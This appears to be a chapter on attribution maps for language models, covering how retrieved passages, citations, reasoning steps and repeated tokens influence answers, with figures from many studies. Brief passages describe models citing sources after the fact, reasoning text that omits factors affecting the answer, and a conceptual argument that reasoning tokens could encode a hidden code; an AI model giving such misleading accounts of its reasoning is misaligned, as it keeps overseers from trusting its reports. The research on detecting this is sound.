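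This problem doesn't simply disappear in larger models. In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested seven Cerebras-GPT models from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. As the models grew, the boost that a false statement gave to its wrong answer fell from 9.69 to 2.30 logits, but the boost from a random word rose from 0.82 to 1.97. Pythia, an independent family of models, showed the same opposite trends. Liu and Chu scored whole sentences in newer models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that the effect of false statements grew slightly with size. The trend therefore seems to depend on what one measures.

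Small groups of attention heads produce much of the effect. Niu and colleagues found that 36 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B promoted repeated words in questions about capital cities. With the distracting text before the question, the wrong city was on average the 38th most probable next token. Switching off those heads lowered it to about 1,290th, much closer to its rank of 1,757th without the text. A map that traces a wrong capital to an irrelevant sentence can therefore identify the cause quite accurately.

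### An answer that contradicts its source

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) edited retrieved passages to contradict a model's earlier answer. They chose a number, usually a year, that appeared in both, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. In one case the altered passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but the model still wrote 1037, the correct year, and cited two of those passages for it.

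A log ratio could show that the passages made the model less likely to write "1037". KL divergence could make it look as if the passages had led the model to write that token, as with "museum" in the leaflet example.

### Facts the model already knows

A supporting passage can also get hardly any colour if the model can already produce the fact without it, as in the pandas example. If "1987" has a probability of 0.92 with the leaflet and 0.90 without it, the score is only 0.02.

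A model that can produce "1987" without the leaflet may still change its answer when the leaflet gives a different year. Suppose that someone changes the leaflet's year to 1978 and the probability of "1987" drops to 0.05. The log ratio of that token's probability between the original and altered versions is 2.9. Deleting the leaflet shows what the model would write without any evidence, while changing the year shows whether the model would follow a leaflet that contradicts that answer.

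The experiment by Abbas and colleagues shows that this is common. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value for 220 of the claims tested. When the passages contained a false value, the model gave that value in 191 of those 220 cases. Deleting the original passages would probably have had little effect on many of these claims, even though passages with a false value could change the model's answer.

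The share of claims in which the model kept the original value ranged from 1.2% to 15.7% across six models of up to 14 billion parameters. The rate depends on how far the false year is from the true one. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the year was changed by two to five years, 8.2% at the standard distance of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. The rate therefore partly measures how readily a model rejects an absurd date. An earlier version of the experiment left the original year in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the rates because the model could still read the right answer.

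Abbas and colleagues then tested whether influence scores could identify the claims that came from memory. They measured this with AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5. The log ratio at the disputed number scored between 0.70 and 0.86, depending on the model. Deleting one passage at a time did worse, at 0.54 to 0.67. ContextCite, which they ran only on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.51 even with 64 random deletions per claim.

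Averaging over a whole sentence also weakened the signal, because only one or two of its tokens carry the disputed value. Even the best scores mainly reflected what the model already knew. On claims that Qwen2.5-7B could answer without the passages, the AUROC of a score closely related to the log ratio fell from 0.78 to 0.65. At best, 45% of the claims that a detector flagged had come from the model's memory, so most warnings based on these scores would be wrong.

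### Citations that follow the wording

The citations that many systems print beside their answers may not show where a claim came from. Wallat and colleagues suspected that models often produce an answer first and then attach a passage that seems to match, which they call post-rationalization. To test this, they had Command R+, a model built for retrieval-augmented generation, answer questions from Wikipedia passages. They then added a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another passage and ran the model again.

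The planted phrase adds no real evidence, so the citation should not change. Wallat and colleagues found that, among answers that repeated the original statement, the model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from an unrelated document and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and checked how often the model would have cited the passage without the planted words. This never happens for relevant passages that the model hadn't originally cited, because removing the planted words restores the original input exactly. Planting four words moved the citation in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions and in 3% on a set based on web pages. In one example, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath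 Ledger for the statement that he plays the Joker. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead.

The comparison also showed that counting citations anywhere in an answer is misleading. When the original answer already cited the altered passage for another statement, the model cited that passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of the new answers. Without the planted words, it cited the passage every time, because Khan and Bhuyan had chosen passages that it already cited.

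The test shows that a few matching words can redirect a citation while the answer stays the same. It doesn't show that the answer came from memory, since the Ledger article was still in the input and may well have supplied it. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that, once the words are in the cartoon summary, a model told to answer from the passages could be said to follow its instructions by citing the summary.

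Experiments on a model's internals support the same conclusion. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant one. They swapped activations between the two runs and recorded how this changed the model's tendency to add a citation. The model's representation of "Uganda" in the question, which also reflects whether the name occurred in the document, strongly affected this tendency. Its representation of the answer was not among the most influential. Strengthening the parts of the network that favoured citing restored more than 90% of missing citations and left the answers almost unchanged.

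Because a citation marker is itself a token, software can colour the source by its influence on the marker. That map would show what led the model to cite the document, but seeing what led it to write "Kampala" requires a separate trace for that word. A citation is also weak evidence of where a claim came from. In the four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested, 89% to 100% of the claims made from memory carried a citation, about the same share as for claims that followed the passages.

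### Two copies or two halves

So far each claim has had a single source, but retrieved documents often overlap. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) points out that it is unrealistic to assume no overlap among documents retrieved for the same question. Suppose two passages each state that the museum opened in 1987. The model gives that year a probability of 0.90 with both passages, 0.88 with either one and 0.05 with neither. Removing one passage gives a leave-one-out score of ln(0.90/0.88), or about 0.02, while removing both gives ln(0.90/0.05), or 2.89. A map built from single deletions would be nearly blank, although the two passages together made the answer 18 times more probable.

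The opposite can happen when an answer needs two facts. One passage might state that the museum opened two years after the bridge, and another that the bridge opened in 1985. Suppose the model assigns "1987" a probability of 0.90 with both passages and 0.05 if either is missing.

| | Two copies of one fact | Two facts, both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out score of each passage | 0.02 | 2.89 |
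| Effect of removing both | 2.89 | 2.89 |
| Shapley value of each passage | 1.45 | 1.45 |

Shapley values fix the blank map by sharing the credit between the copies, as with the two web pages about the shop. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) makes the same argument for owners of nearly identical training data, who would all get a score near zero from single deletions. But the two columns of the table have identical Shapley values. In the first column, either passage is enough to check the claim. In the second, the claim follows only from both passages together, so a reader who opens only one will find no support for 1987. Showing the leave-one-out scores next to the Shapley values would distinguish the two cases.

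Each copy's highlight gets paler as the number of copies grows. If any one of five copies is enough, each gets a fifth of the total, or about 0.58, even though it states the fact as clearly as before. ContextCite, which deletes pieces at random, can also understate repeated evidence. It keeps each piece with a probability of one half, so it removes all five copies together in only one run in 32 on average. With 32 runs, there is a 36% chance that this never happens, and ContextCite would then estimate almost no effect for any of the copies.

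Several highlighted passages are also not necessarily independent evidence. According to *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), repeating or paraphrasing a claim influences models more than independent sources do. Five websites that reprint one press release may make a model much more likely to give an answer, but they support that answer no better than the press release alone.

The same problem arises between single words. In *XPROMPT*, Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024) discuss the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". Masking either "doctor" or "patient" alone changes little, because the remaining word still suggests the missing one. Masking both removes the subject of the story. They argue that scoring one word at a time would make "his" look like the most important word in the prompt.

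Their method, also known as JoPA (joint prompt attribution), looks for a group of words that matter together. The user chooses the size of the group, $k$, and the software searches for the mask $m$ that does the most damage to the original output $Y$:

$$\max_m \; \big[\, p(Y \mid x) - p(Y \mid m \odot x) \,\big] \quad \text{with exactly } k \text{ tokens of the prompt } x \text{ masked}$$

Trying every group would take too long, since a prompt of 100 tokens contains about 75 million groups of five. JoPA instead computes the gradients once and starts by masking the $k$ tokens with the largest gradients. It then repeatedly swaps a masked token for an unmasked one, favouring tokens with large gradients, and keeps the swap if the original output becomes less probable. This finds a good group but not necessarily the best one, and the result depends on $k$. With $k = 1$, the method would again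 miss the doctor and the patient.

### Turning a map into a check

To check a claim, the reader has to compare it with what the passage means. A highlight can show where to start, but the reader needs the whole sentence, because the highlighted "1987" may be the year of the repairs or follow the word "not". If the sentence gives only half of the evidence, the reader has to find the other half. The reader also has to check the unhighlighted passages, since the fact that best supports the claim may not be highlighted if the model could produce it without the document or if it appears twice.

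An entailment model, like the one Qi and colleagues used, can do part of this work automatically. The software should first write the claim out in full, because a sentence like "It opened then" can't be tested by itself. It should then test the claim against all the documents, including combinations of passages if the claim depends on several facts.

Such entailment tests can miss unsupported numbers. In 35 cases, Qwen2.5-7B kept the original number after Abbas and colleagues had replaced it in the passages, so none of the passages it cited contained that number. The entailment model gave these claims an average score of 0.33, higher than the 0.21 it gave to claims that followed the passages, even though nearly all of the latter matched the cited text. Three other entailment models were no better at telling the two groups apart. For dates and quantities, it makes sense to also compare the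 claim directly with the passage.

A claim can pass all of these checks and still be false. When Abbas and colleagues changed the first iPhone's release year to 1967 in the source passages, Qwen2.5-7B answered that Apple had released it on June 29, 1967, and cited the altered passages. Those passages influenced the answer and support it. The larger Qwen2.5-14B often repeated a planted date but added that the source looked wrong. It included such a warning in about a quarter of all its records. To check whether a date is true, readers need sources other than the documents the model was given.

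## Can a map show how the steps of a chain of reasoning are linked?

Many language models write reasoning tokens between the source documents and the answer. In the earlier example, one passage dates the bridge to 1985 and the other says the museum opened two years later. The model writes "The bridge opened in 1985, and 1985 + 2 = 1987", then answers "1987". Software deletes one passage at a time, keeps the reasoning in place, and measures the answer's probability again. The probability hardly changes, because the model can copy "1987" from the reasoning. Both passages therefore look irrelevant, although the model needed both to work out the year.

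The low scores correctly measure direct influence, which doesn't pass through text the model wrote in between. But tracing where the year came from requires propagated influence, which runs from the input through the model's own text. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the two can differ by giving Qwen-3 8B a long text with a chain of variable assignments scattered through it. When the model answered immediately, 19% of the credit for its answer went to the input. When it reasoned first, only 7% did, because most of the credit went to the reasoning tokens. The recovery rate, here the proportion of the planted evidence that ranked in the top 10% of input tokens, fell from 26% to 9%.

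The smaller share of credit can't by itself explain the lower recovery rate, because the ranking leaves out the model's own text. The order of the input tokens must also have got worse. A random order would put 10% of the evidence in the top tenth, so 9% is no better than chance.

These percentages come from a single example, and the paper's main text attributes the recovery figures to AttnLRP while its appendix attributes them to a deletion method. Larger tests of the same task, with 100 examples per setting, support the general point, since the deletion method recovered only 1% to 6% of the evidence when the model reasoned first.

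### Adding up the paths

CAGE, the method that Walker and Ewetz propose, calculates propagated influence from their table of direct influence, which has one row for each generated token. Any attribution method can supply the scores. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its total, so that every row adds up to one. If $A$ is the resulting table, the total influence is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

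where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term contains the direct influences, the second contains the paths that pass through one token on the way, and the third contains the paths through two. The sum ends after a finite number of terms because a token can only influence later ones.

Suppose the input consists of a fact and a question, and the model writes one reasoning token before its answer.

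| | Fact | Question | Reasoning token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on the reasoning token | 0.80 | 0.20 | – |
| Direct influence on the answer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Propagated influence on the answer | 0.77 | 0.23 | – |

The fact and the question have equal direct influence. CAGE computes the fact's propagated influence by adding the path through the reasoning token to the direct path, which gives 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.77. For the question, the same sum gives 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.23. The matrix formula is the one to implement, because the paper's separate formula for one token, taken literally, leaves out paths through more than one intermediate token.

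### What the sum assumes

Since every row adds up to one, CAGE always assigns all of the credit to the input, so its map can't be blank even when the reasoning comes entirely from parametric knowledge. For example, if the model recalled "1985" from its training, the passages might have raw scores of only 0.02 and 0.01 for that token. Scaling turns these into 0.67 and 0.33, and CAGE passes them on as if the passages had supplied the year.

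The sum also assumes that influence passes through a step in fixed proportions. Suppose the model writes "The bridge, a steel arch, opened in 1985", taking the design from one passage and the year from another. If each passage accounts for half of this sentence, and the sentence accounts for 0.9 of the answer, the map gives each passage 0.45. But the answer, the museum's opening year, depends only on the bridge's year, so deleting the passage about the design wouldn't change it. The problem is worse when the map treats whole sentences as units, as CAGE does in all its experiments to save computation.

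Walker and Ewetz acknowledge that propagation in CAGE is linear and that the method is an abstraction rather than a description of the model's internal computation. They also acknowledge that setting negative scores to zero discards real inhibitory effects. They do it because passing negative scores along many paths makes totals flip sign or cancel out. They scale the scores because some totals would otherwise become enormous. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) uses absolute values to keep the size of negative scores, on the grounds that tokens with negative scores may belong to a wrong approach the model had to try before it found the right one.

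An experiment on 100 questions partly supports the scaling. When the scores for Qwen3-8B came from sentence deletion, CAGE had an area under the deletion curve of 0.186 (lower is better), compared with 0.212 without the scaling and 0.241 for direct influence alone. But when the scores came from attention multiplied by integrated gradients, CAGE did slightly better without the scaling, at 0.346 compared with 0.351.

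### Results on arithmetic problems

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on school arithmetic problems of at least three sentences, with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted between the real ones. They traced the last sentence of each solution back to the problem. Their measure, attribution coverage, is the proportion of real sentences whose share of the credit is within 50% of an equal share. With four real sentences, an equal share is 25%, so a sentence counts if it gets between 12.5% and 37.5%.

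CAGE had higher coverage than direct influence in 17 of 20 combinations of model and scoring method, and in the other three it was lower by less than 0.01. The gains were largest for methods that delete or replace sentences. Coverage rose from 0.19 to 0.44 with plain deletion on Qwen3-4B, but stayed at 0.58 with integrated gradients on Qwen3-8B. The average gain across all combinations was 40%. The best coverage was only 0.64, so even in the best case more than a third of the real sentences got too little or too much credit.

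Coverage treats every original sentence as equally important, which is rarely true of a word problem. It also gives higher scores to any method that spreads credit evenly, and adding up many paths may do that even if the paths are wrong. The deletion tests on the same problems don't have this bias. CAGE beat direct influence in all 40, reducing the area under the curve by 16% on average.

### FlashTrace: whole spans and repeated rounds

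A table with a row for every token becomes slow to compute when the reasoning runs to thousands of tokens. FlashTrace, the method that Pan and colleagues developed, scores a whole span of text at once. In a single attention head, source token $j$ contributes its transformed value vector $v_j$ to each target token $i$, multiplied by the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$. Since $v_j$ is the same for every target, the contributions to a span $S$ add up to

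$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij}$$

The software can therefore add up the attention weights first and compute the vector once for each source token. Each token's score is how much the span's combined representation would shrink without that token's contribution. On a generated text of 5,000 tokens, FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds, compared with more than 38 minutes for the fastest earlier method, information flow routes.

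To trace influence through the reasoning, FlashTrace first scores the final answer. It then takes the reasoning tokens as a new target, weighted by the scores they have just received, and repeats the calculation. If $w^{(k)}$ holds the input scores from round $k$ and $\rho_k$ is the share of credit that went to the reasoning in that round, the final scores are

$$w = w^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w^{(1)} + \rho_0 \rho_1\, w^{(2)} + \dots$$

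With a single reasoning token, one extra round gives the same 0.77 and 0.23 as CAGE. Suppose instead that there is a second reasoning token, which gives 0.9 of its credit to the first and 0.05 each to the fact and the question. The answer gives 0.9 of its credit to the second reasoning token and 0.05 to each input. After one extra round, the fact and the question are still equal at 0.095 each, and the other 0.81 is on the first reasoning token. A second extra round brings them to 0.743 and 0.257. Pan and colleagues use one extra round in their main experiments and found that more rounds brought little benefit.

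According to the conference summary of *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, a paper at ICML 2026, FlashTrace gives more faithful explanations for long documents, multi-step questions, mathematics and code. Its gains depend heavily on the task. The table gives recovery rates on inputs of 1,024 tokens.

| Task | FlashTrace | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Look up two keys | 48.3% | 47.1% |
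| Look up eight keys | 7.5% | 7.6% |
| Find two values for one key | 55.6% | 57.5% |
| Follow a chain of four variables | 75.5% | 25.3% |
| Follow a chain of ten variables | 51.4% | 17.3% |
| Answer questions that need several facts | 38.4% | 33.5% |

FlashTrace is far ahead on chains of variables, where the model must follow one assignment to the next. It gains little or nothing on most of the lookups, and with eight keys neither figure reaches the 10% expected from a random order. On competition mathematics, its area under the deletion curve was 0.348, compared with 0.354 for information flow routes (lower is better). Its lead was clearer on MAS, which also accounts for the size of the scores, at 0.446 against 0.490.

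The two kinds of test sometimes rank methods differently. On the chain of four variables, information flow routes recovered only a third as much of the evidence as FlashTrace but did slightly better on the deletion curve (0.102 against 0.110, where lower is better). This may be because deleting any one link breaks the chain, so a map that finds only some of the links can still do well on a deletion test.

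The extra round's contribution is also unclear. On MorehopQA, a set of multi-step questions, the area under the deletion curve was 0.127 without the extra round and 0.128 with it, and MAS improved only from 0.209 to 0.205. Pan and colleagues describe the improvement as significant, but these figures suggest that most of FlashTrace's lead on MorehopQA comes from scoring the span as a whole. Running the same comparison on the variable chains would show whether the large gains there depend on the extra round.

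### Counting every path, including those from images

*Tracing the Evidence* presents VTRACE, which adds up all paths, as CAGE does, for models that take in both images and text. In one example, a model had to use a police officer's cap to answer a question. The relevant image patch ranked 164th of 176 by direct influence, 51st when only the strongest path through the reasoning was followed, and second when VTRACE added up all the paths, including those through the words "wearing" and "badge". Many weak paths had carried the evidence, so a method that kept only the strongest would have missed most of it.

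VTRACE divides the whole table by its largest entry instead of scaling each row to one, so if a reasoning token has only weak links to earlier text, they stay weak. A constant sets the weight given to longer paths. VTRACE also corrects the balance between images and text, because existing methods tend to rank option letters and punctuation above the relevant part of a picture. It masks the whole image, all of the text and then both, and uses the resulting drops in probability to divide the total credit between image and text.

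Tracing multiple steps clearly helped. With image and text tokens in a single ranking, the area under the deletion curve was 0.187 for the full method and 0.273 without indirect paths. VTRACE also beat FlashTrace, for example scoring 0.178 against 0.241 on a set of visual mathematics problems. VTRACE did about equally well on right and wrong answers, at 0.171 and 0.176. Pan and colleagues had kept only correctly answered questions, so their results don't show how well FlashTrace explains errors.

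The deletion tests for FlashTrace and VTRACE score the probability of the whole response, both reasoning and answer. Deleting the passage about the bridge would lower the probability of "1985" in the reasoning even if the final "1987" stayed just as likely. The tests therefore mix influence on the answer with influence on every step before it. They also keep the wording of the response fixed. A more direct test would delete the passage, let the model write new reasoning several times and count how often it still answers 1987. That would take much more computation, but it would measure what propagated influence is meant to estimate.

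### Links between individual steps

Some readers want to know which part of the reasoning, rather than the input, led to the conclusion. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call finding this part "thought attribution." They used AT2, which learns how much to rely on each attention head, to trace a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model's answers back to its reasoning. One set of questions required reasoning about a passage, and the other asked for opinions on global issues. AT2 predicted the effects of deleting sentences or tokens about as well as methods that run many deletions for every new answer, and better than gradients or averaged attention.

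AT2 measures direct influence on the answer, so an important early step can score low if a later step restates its result. If the model writes "1987" in its reasoning, checks the sum and writes "1987" again, the second mention may get most of the score. Running a method like this again, with the second mention as the target, would show whether it depended on the first.

Deleting a step also removes it for every later step. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) isolates one link by setting the attention weights from a later step to an earlier one to zero and recomputing the output of the attention heads. The text stays intact, and other steps can still draw on the earlier one. This is useful for checking whether step 7 used step 3 directly, but step 7 may still get the same information through step 5.

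*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) instead looks for steps that many paths pass through. The method builds a graph from attention weights, sends one unit of influence from the question towards the answer and records the share that passes through each token. Tokens with a large share are hubs, which the method gives more weight in reinforcement learning. The researchers tested the effect on the outcome of altering 20% of the tokens, chosen in different ways. Because the method calculates the flow from attention weights, hubs need this kind of test before anyone treats them as the steps that mattered.

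### Where a wrong answer went wrong

When a model makes a mistake, a map of the wrong token alone can be hard to interpret. Suppose the model answers 1985 instead of 1987. The question's "when" makes both years more probable, so it scores highly but doesn't explain the choice between them. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, therefore trace the difference between the two logits:

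$$\Delta = \text{logit}(\text{wrong token}) - \text{logit}(\text{correct token})$$

AttnLRP then divides this difference among the input tokens. Tokens with positive scores favoured the error, and those with negative scores favoured the correct answer. Influence common to both cancels out.

They applied this to failures by small Qwen3 models on tests of instruction following, mathematics, programming and tasks for AI agents. For each failure, they looked for the first token at which the output went wrong. They kept the case only if replacing that token put the output back on a correct path and the model had given the wrong token a clearly higher probability than the replacement. This left 41% of the mathematics failures and 17% to 21% of the others, about 200 of 926 cases in all.

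In most of the usable cases outside mathematics, the researchers could see a likely cause in the heat map. The most common pattern was too little weight on a relevant word. One prompt asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style and forbade commas, but Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The word "commas" in the instruction hardly counted against the comma in this model, but clearly did in the larger Qwen3-4B. Masking the highest-scored tokens, about two on average, was enough to turn a model away from its error.

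Tracing the scores layer by layer still left many of the mathematics failures unexplained. In one, the model wrote that $(1.0175)^{20}$ is about 1.4 and then chose "0" instead of "1" as the next digit. A map can highlight the numbers in the expression, but the model made its mistake when calculating the power, and the text doesn't contain that calculation.

The finding about underweighted words also relies on the researchers' judgement of which words should have mattered. Two of them checked each case, but both knew the correct answer, which someone debugging a new failure often doesn't know. Tan and colleagues leave to future work the errors that build up over several steps, for which a map of linked reasoning would be most useful.

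### Heavy use without much help

Reasoning tokens can receive high attribution and still do little to separate a right answer from a wrong one. *Is Reasoning Always Useful?* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studied a search model that writes reasoning about a query before comparing it with images, videos and documents. The reasoning raised the model's average score from 61.7 to 64.5, but the benefit varied widely by query. It moved the query closer to the correct item in 56.6% of cases, but in more than a quarter of those, it moved the query even closer to a wrong one.

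They used integrated gradients to score each reasoning token $z$ for its contribution to the match with the right item and with the most similar wrong item, then took the difference:

$$u(z) = a^{+}(z) - a^{-}(z)$$

Suppose the query is a photograph of the museum and the model writes "a brick building with a tower". If "tower" adds 0.30 to the match with the museum and 0.32 to the match with a church, a map for the museum shades the word dark, even though it slightly favours the church. Reasoning tokens received 64.5% of the attribution, but 66.2% of the five highest-scored tokens were the same for the right and wrong items. In 44.1% of cases, the reasoning as a whole favoured the wrong item. Only 6.1% met a strict test for whether the reasoning separated the two.

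To test this, Fan and colleagues blanked the highly scored tokens that both items shared. The right item's lead grew by 0.0027 on average, and the wrong item's similarity fell by 0.0018. These changes are small, but the average effect of the reasoning on the lead was only 0.0056. The model ranks search results rather than writing answers, so the percentages may not apply to a chatbot. A chatbot's reader can still make the same comparison by asking for the map of a rejected answer and checking whether the same steps are dark.

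### A link is not an inference

Even an accurate map of influence doesn't show that one step follows logically from another. Suppose the model writes "The bridge opened in 1985, and the museum opened two years later, so the museum opened in 1988." The map could link "1988" to "1985" and "two" as strongly as it would link the correct year, because the model used the same words but added them up wrongly. A map can also miss a logical link. If a proof needs a premise that the model already knows, deleting that premise from the text may have no effect on the next step.

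The text of the reasoning may not describe the computation either. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare reasoning tokens to notes on a whiteboard, written by someone who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word between losses. The notes need to contain whatever helps with the next word, but they needn't record every calculation, and the writer may use a private code. An observer who reads them as an explanation could misunderstand them completely.

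Their mathematical example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that starts 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number after the first is the sum of products of earlier ones, so 42 is 1 × 14 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 5 × 1 + 14 × 1. A program that writes out the sequence needs the earlier numbers to compute the next, but a reader can't tell its method from the numbers. The program could add 10 to each number it writes and subtract 10 when it reads the number back, which would produce 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 and 52. It would work just as well, but its output would mislead anyone who took it literally.

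An attribution map can recover part of what the text leaves out. Suppose one program computes the Catalan number 42 by multiplying and adding the five earlier ones, and another multiplies 14 by 3, using a shorter formula that needs only the previous Catalan number. Both write the same text, but a map would colour all five earlier numbers for the first program and only 14 for the second. The map would not show that the first program multiplies and adds, or that 52 stands for 42 when a program writes one in place of the other.

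Levy and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't show that current models use hidden codes of this kind. They note that training on ordinary language may lead models to use words in roughly their usual sense. They also review experiments in which models didn't mention factors that had affected their answers or ignored details in their own reasoning. A map could help find both problems. If a hint in the question strongly influences the answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the map should trace some of the credit for the answer directly to the hint.

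### Highlighted connectives

A dark "therefore" on a map looks like proof that the model drew a conclusion there, because words such as "therefore", "so" and "wait" seem to mark how the steps of an argument are linked. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured the probability of such words at the start of each paragraph of reasoning. In a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, "Therefore" had an average probability of 4.1% when the final answer was correct and 1.6% when it was wrong. For "Wait", the figures were 15.4% and 25.8%. These probabilities also tracked the model's own confidence ratings.

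These are correlations, and they vary between models. "The" was more probable in correct reasoning for the DeepSeek model but in incorrect reasoning for QwQ-32B. A model may write "Therefore" because it is already close to an answer, and the word may not affect that answer.

Maps of uncertainty, which colour each token by how many other tokens the model might plausibly have written, can mark the same words. Uncertainty is often high at the start of a paragraph, where "Therefore", "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively" may all be plausible. An influence map based on KL divergence can also darken "Therefore" if an earlier step made "Wait" less likely, much as the leaflet changed the alternatives to "in". The reader needs to know which quantity the colour represents before treating the word as a step in an argument.

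The same connective, such as "wait", can also play different roles within one piece of reasoning. Hwang and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short at successive points, asked for an answer each time and recorded the probability of the correct answer. When the model got the answer right, this probability typically jumped at one point instead of rising gradually. A "wait" before the jump usually led the model to reconsider or extend its approach, and one after the jump usually led it to check an answer it had already reached.

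## What can a map show about repetition in an answer?

When the same words appear twice in an answer, the model may have copied them from a document, restated something it wrote earlier, or fallen into a loop in which each copy makes the next one more likely. A reader can't always tell these causes apart from the text alone, but they should leave different patterns in the score table.

Suppose the museum's leaflet says that an architect called Keller designed both the museum and the library next door. The model answers "The architect of the museum was Keller. The architect of the library was Keller." To remove the first "Keller" from the prefix, the software replaces it with "a local woman", so that the sentence still makes sense. In another answer, the model gets stuck and writes "Visitors love the museum" ten times. The table gives log ratios calculated from invented probabilities.

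| Token | Without the leaflet | Without the earlier mentions | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| First "Keller" (copied) | 2.89 | – | – |
| Second "Keller" (restated) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 2.97 |
| Tenth "Visitors" (looping) | 0.00 | 3.50 | 3.90 |

When the model copies text, the source gets a high score. In the loop, the leaflet makes no difference, but removing all nine earlier copies makes the tenth far less probable. The restated name scores low in the first two columns because either the leaflet or the first mention is enough on its own, like the two web pages that list the shop as closed on Mondays. If the leaflet didn't name Keller, the first mention would get a high score.

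### Why a second mention looks independent

At its first mention, "Keller" has a probability of 0.90 with the leaflet and 0.05 without it, which gives the score of 2.89. By the second mention, the prefix already contains the name, and the software keeps the prefix when it deletes the leaflet. The probabilities are then 0.97 and 0.90, so the score is only 0.07. An output-side map would show the first "Keller" dark and the second almost white, although the leaflet states both facts. The second score can't show whether the model guessed who designed the library, though a reader might conclude that it did. The name would be just as pale if the leaflet didn't mention the library.

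Scores also fade within a single phrase. *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) shows a model completing "To innovate, one should" with "think outside the box". The table gives each new word's probability and the share of its credit that goes to "innovate".

| | "think" | "outside" | "the" | "box" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
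| Share of credit on "innovate" | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Probability of the word | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

When the model writes "box", most of the credit goes to the idiom's earlier words. This is accurate, since almost anyone could finish "think outside the". But the column for "think" is more useful for understanding why the answer contains the idiom, because other words were still plausible at that point. The numbers come from one illustration with an unnamed model, so they only show what the pattern looks like.

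Credit drifts towards the model's own text even when nothing is repeated. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) traced sampled continuations of 40 texts over up to 32 positions and found that credit moved from the original text to the newly generated words as the continuation went on. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) reports that in short answers to 120 factual questions, the generated prefix received 29% of the credit and the question 25%. Much of the rest went to formatting tokens. Nguyen calls it the "self-attribution fallacy" to conclude that the prompt didn't matter because most of the credit fell on the prefix.

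His alternative is to keep the prefix in the input but let only the prompt receive credit. This changed about half of the five highest-scored prompt tokens. The leaflet would still get little credit for the second "Keller", though, because the name's appearance in the prefix already makes it likely to be repeated.

### Facts already on a list

Earlier text can also influence what a model avoids repeating. Walker and Ewetz gave a model five facts and told it to list three. It listed facts 2, 3 and 5, and they mapped which sentences of the prompt had influenced the last two items. A map of direct influence highlighted facts 3 and 5. CAGE, their method for tracing influence through intermediate text, also highlighted fact 2, because fact 2 had influenced the first item, which then influenced the later ones. They interpreted this as the model keeping track of which facts it had used to avoid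 repeating them.

They didn't test that reading. They had sampled the three facts themselves and supplied the finished list, so the model never selected what to list next. The items also follow the order of the prompt, so the first one may have made fact 3 more probable simply by indicating how far down the prompt the list had reached. CAGE beat direct influence in all 40 deletion tests on lists of this kind, across four models, which supports the link between items but doesn't explain it.

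A direct test would measure how likely the model is to list fact 2 next, once with fact 2 already on the list and once with another fact in its place. If the model avoids reuse, the probability should be lower in the first case. CAGE couldn't display this result, because the earlier mention's influence would be negative and CAGE sets negative scores to zero.

### How a model copies

Models also contain components that make repetition more likely. The best known are induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) gives the rule as "[A][B]…[A] → [B]". If the leaflet mentions the "Harbour Gallery" and the answer has just reached "Harbour", the head finds the earlier "Harbour" and raises the probability of "Gallery", the token that followed it.

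The earlier "Harbour" may be in the leaflet or in the model's own answer, since both are part of the same input. Copying from a document and repeating an earlier sentence can therefore rely on the same heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that these heads also underlie much of a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input.

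Some attention heads copy by meaning instead of token by token. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) call them concept induction heads in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. When Llama-2-7B was about to copy "windowpane", which is split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane", the token-level heads attended to "window". The concept-level heads attended to "ane", where the model had information about the whole word. An attention map can therefore highlight the end of a word when the model is about to write its beginning.

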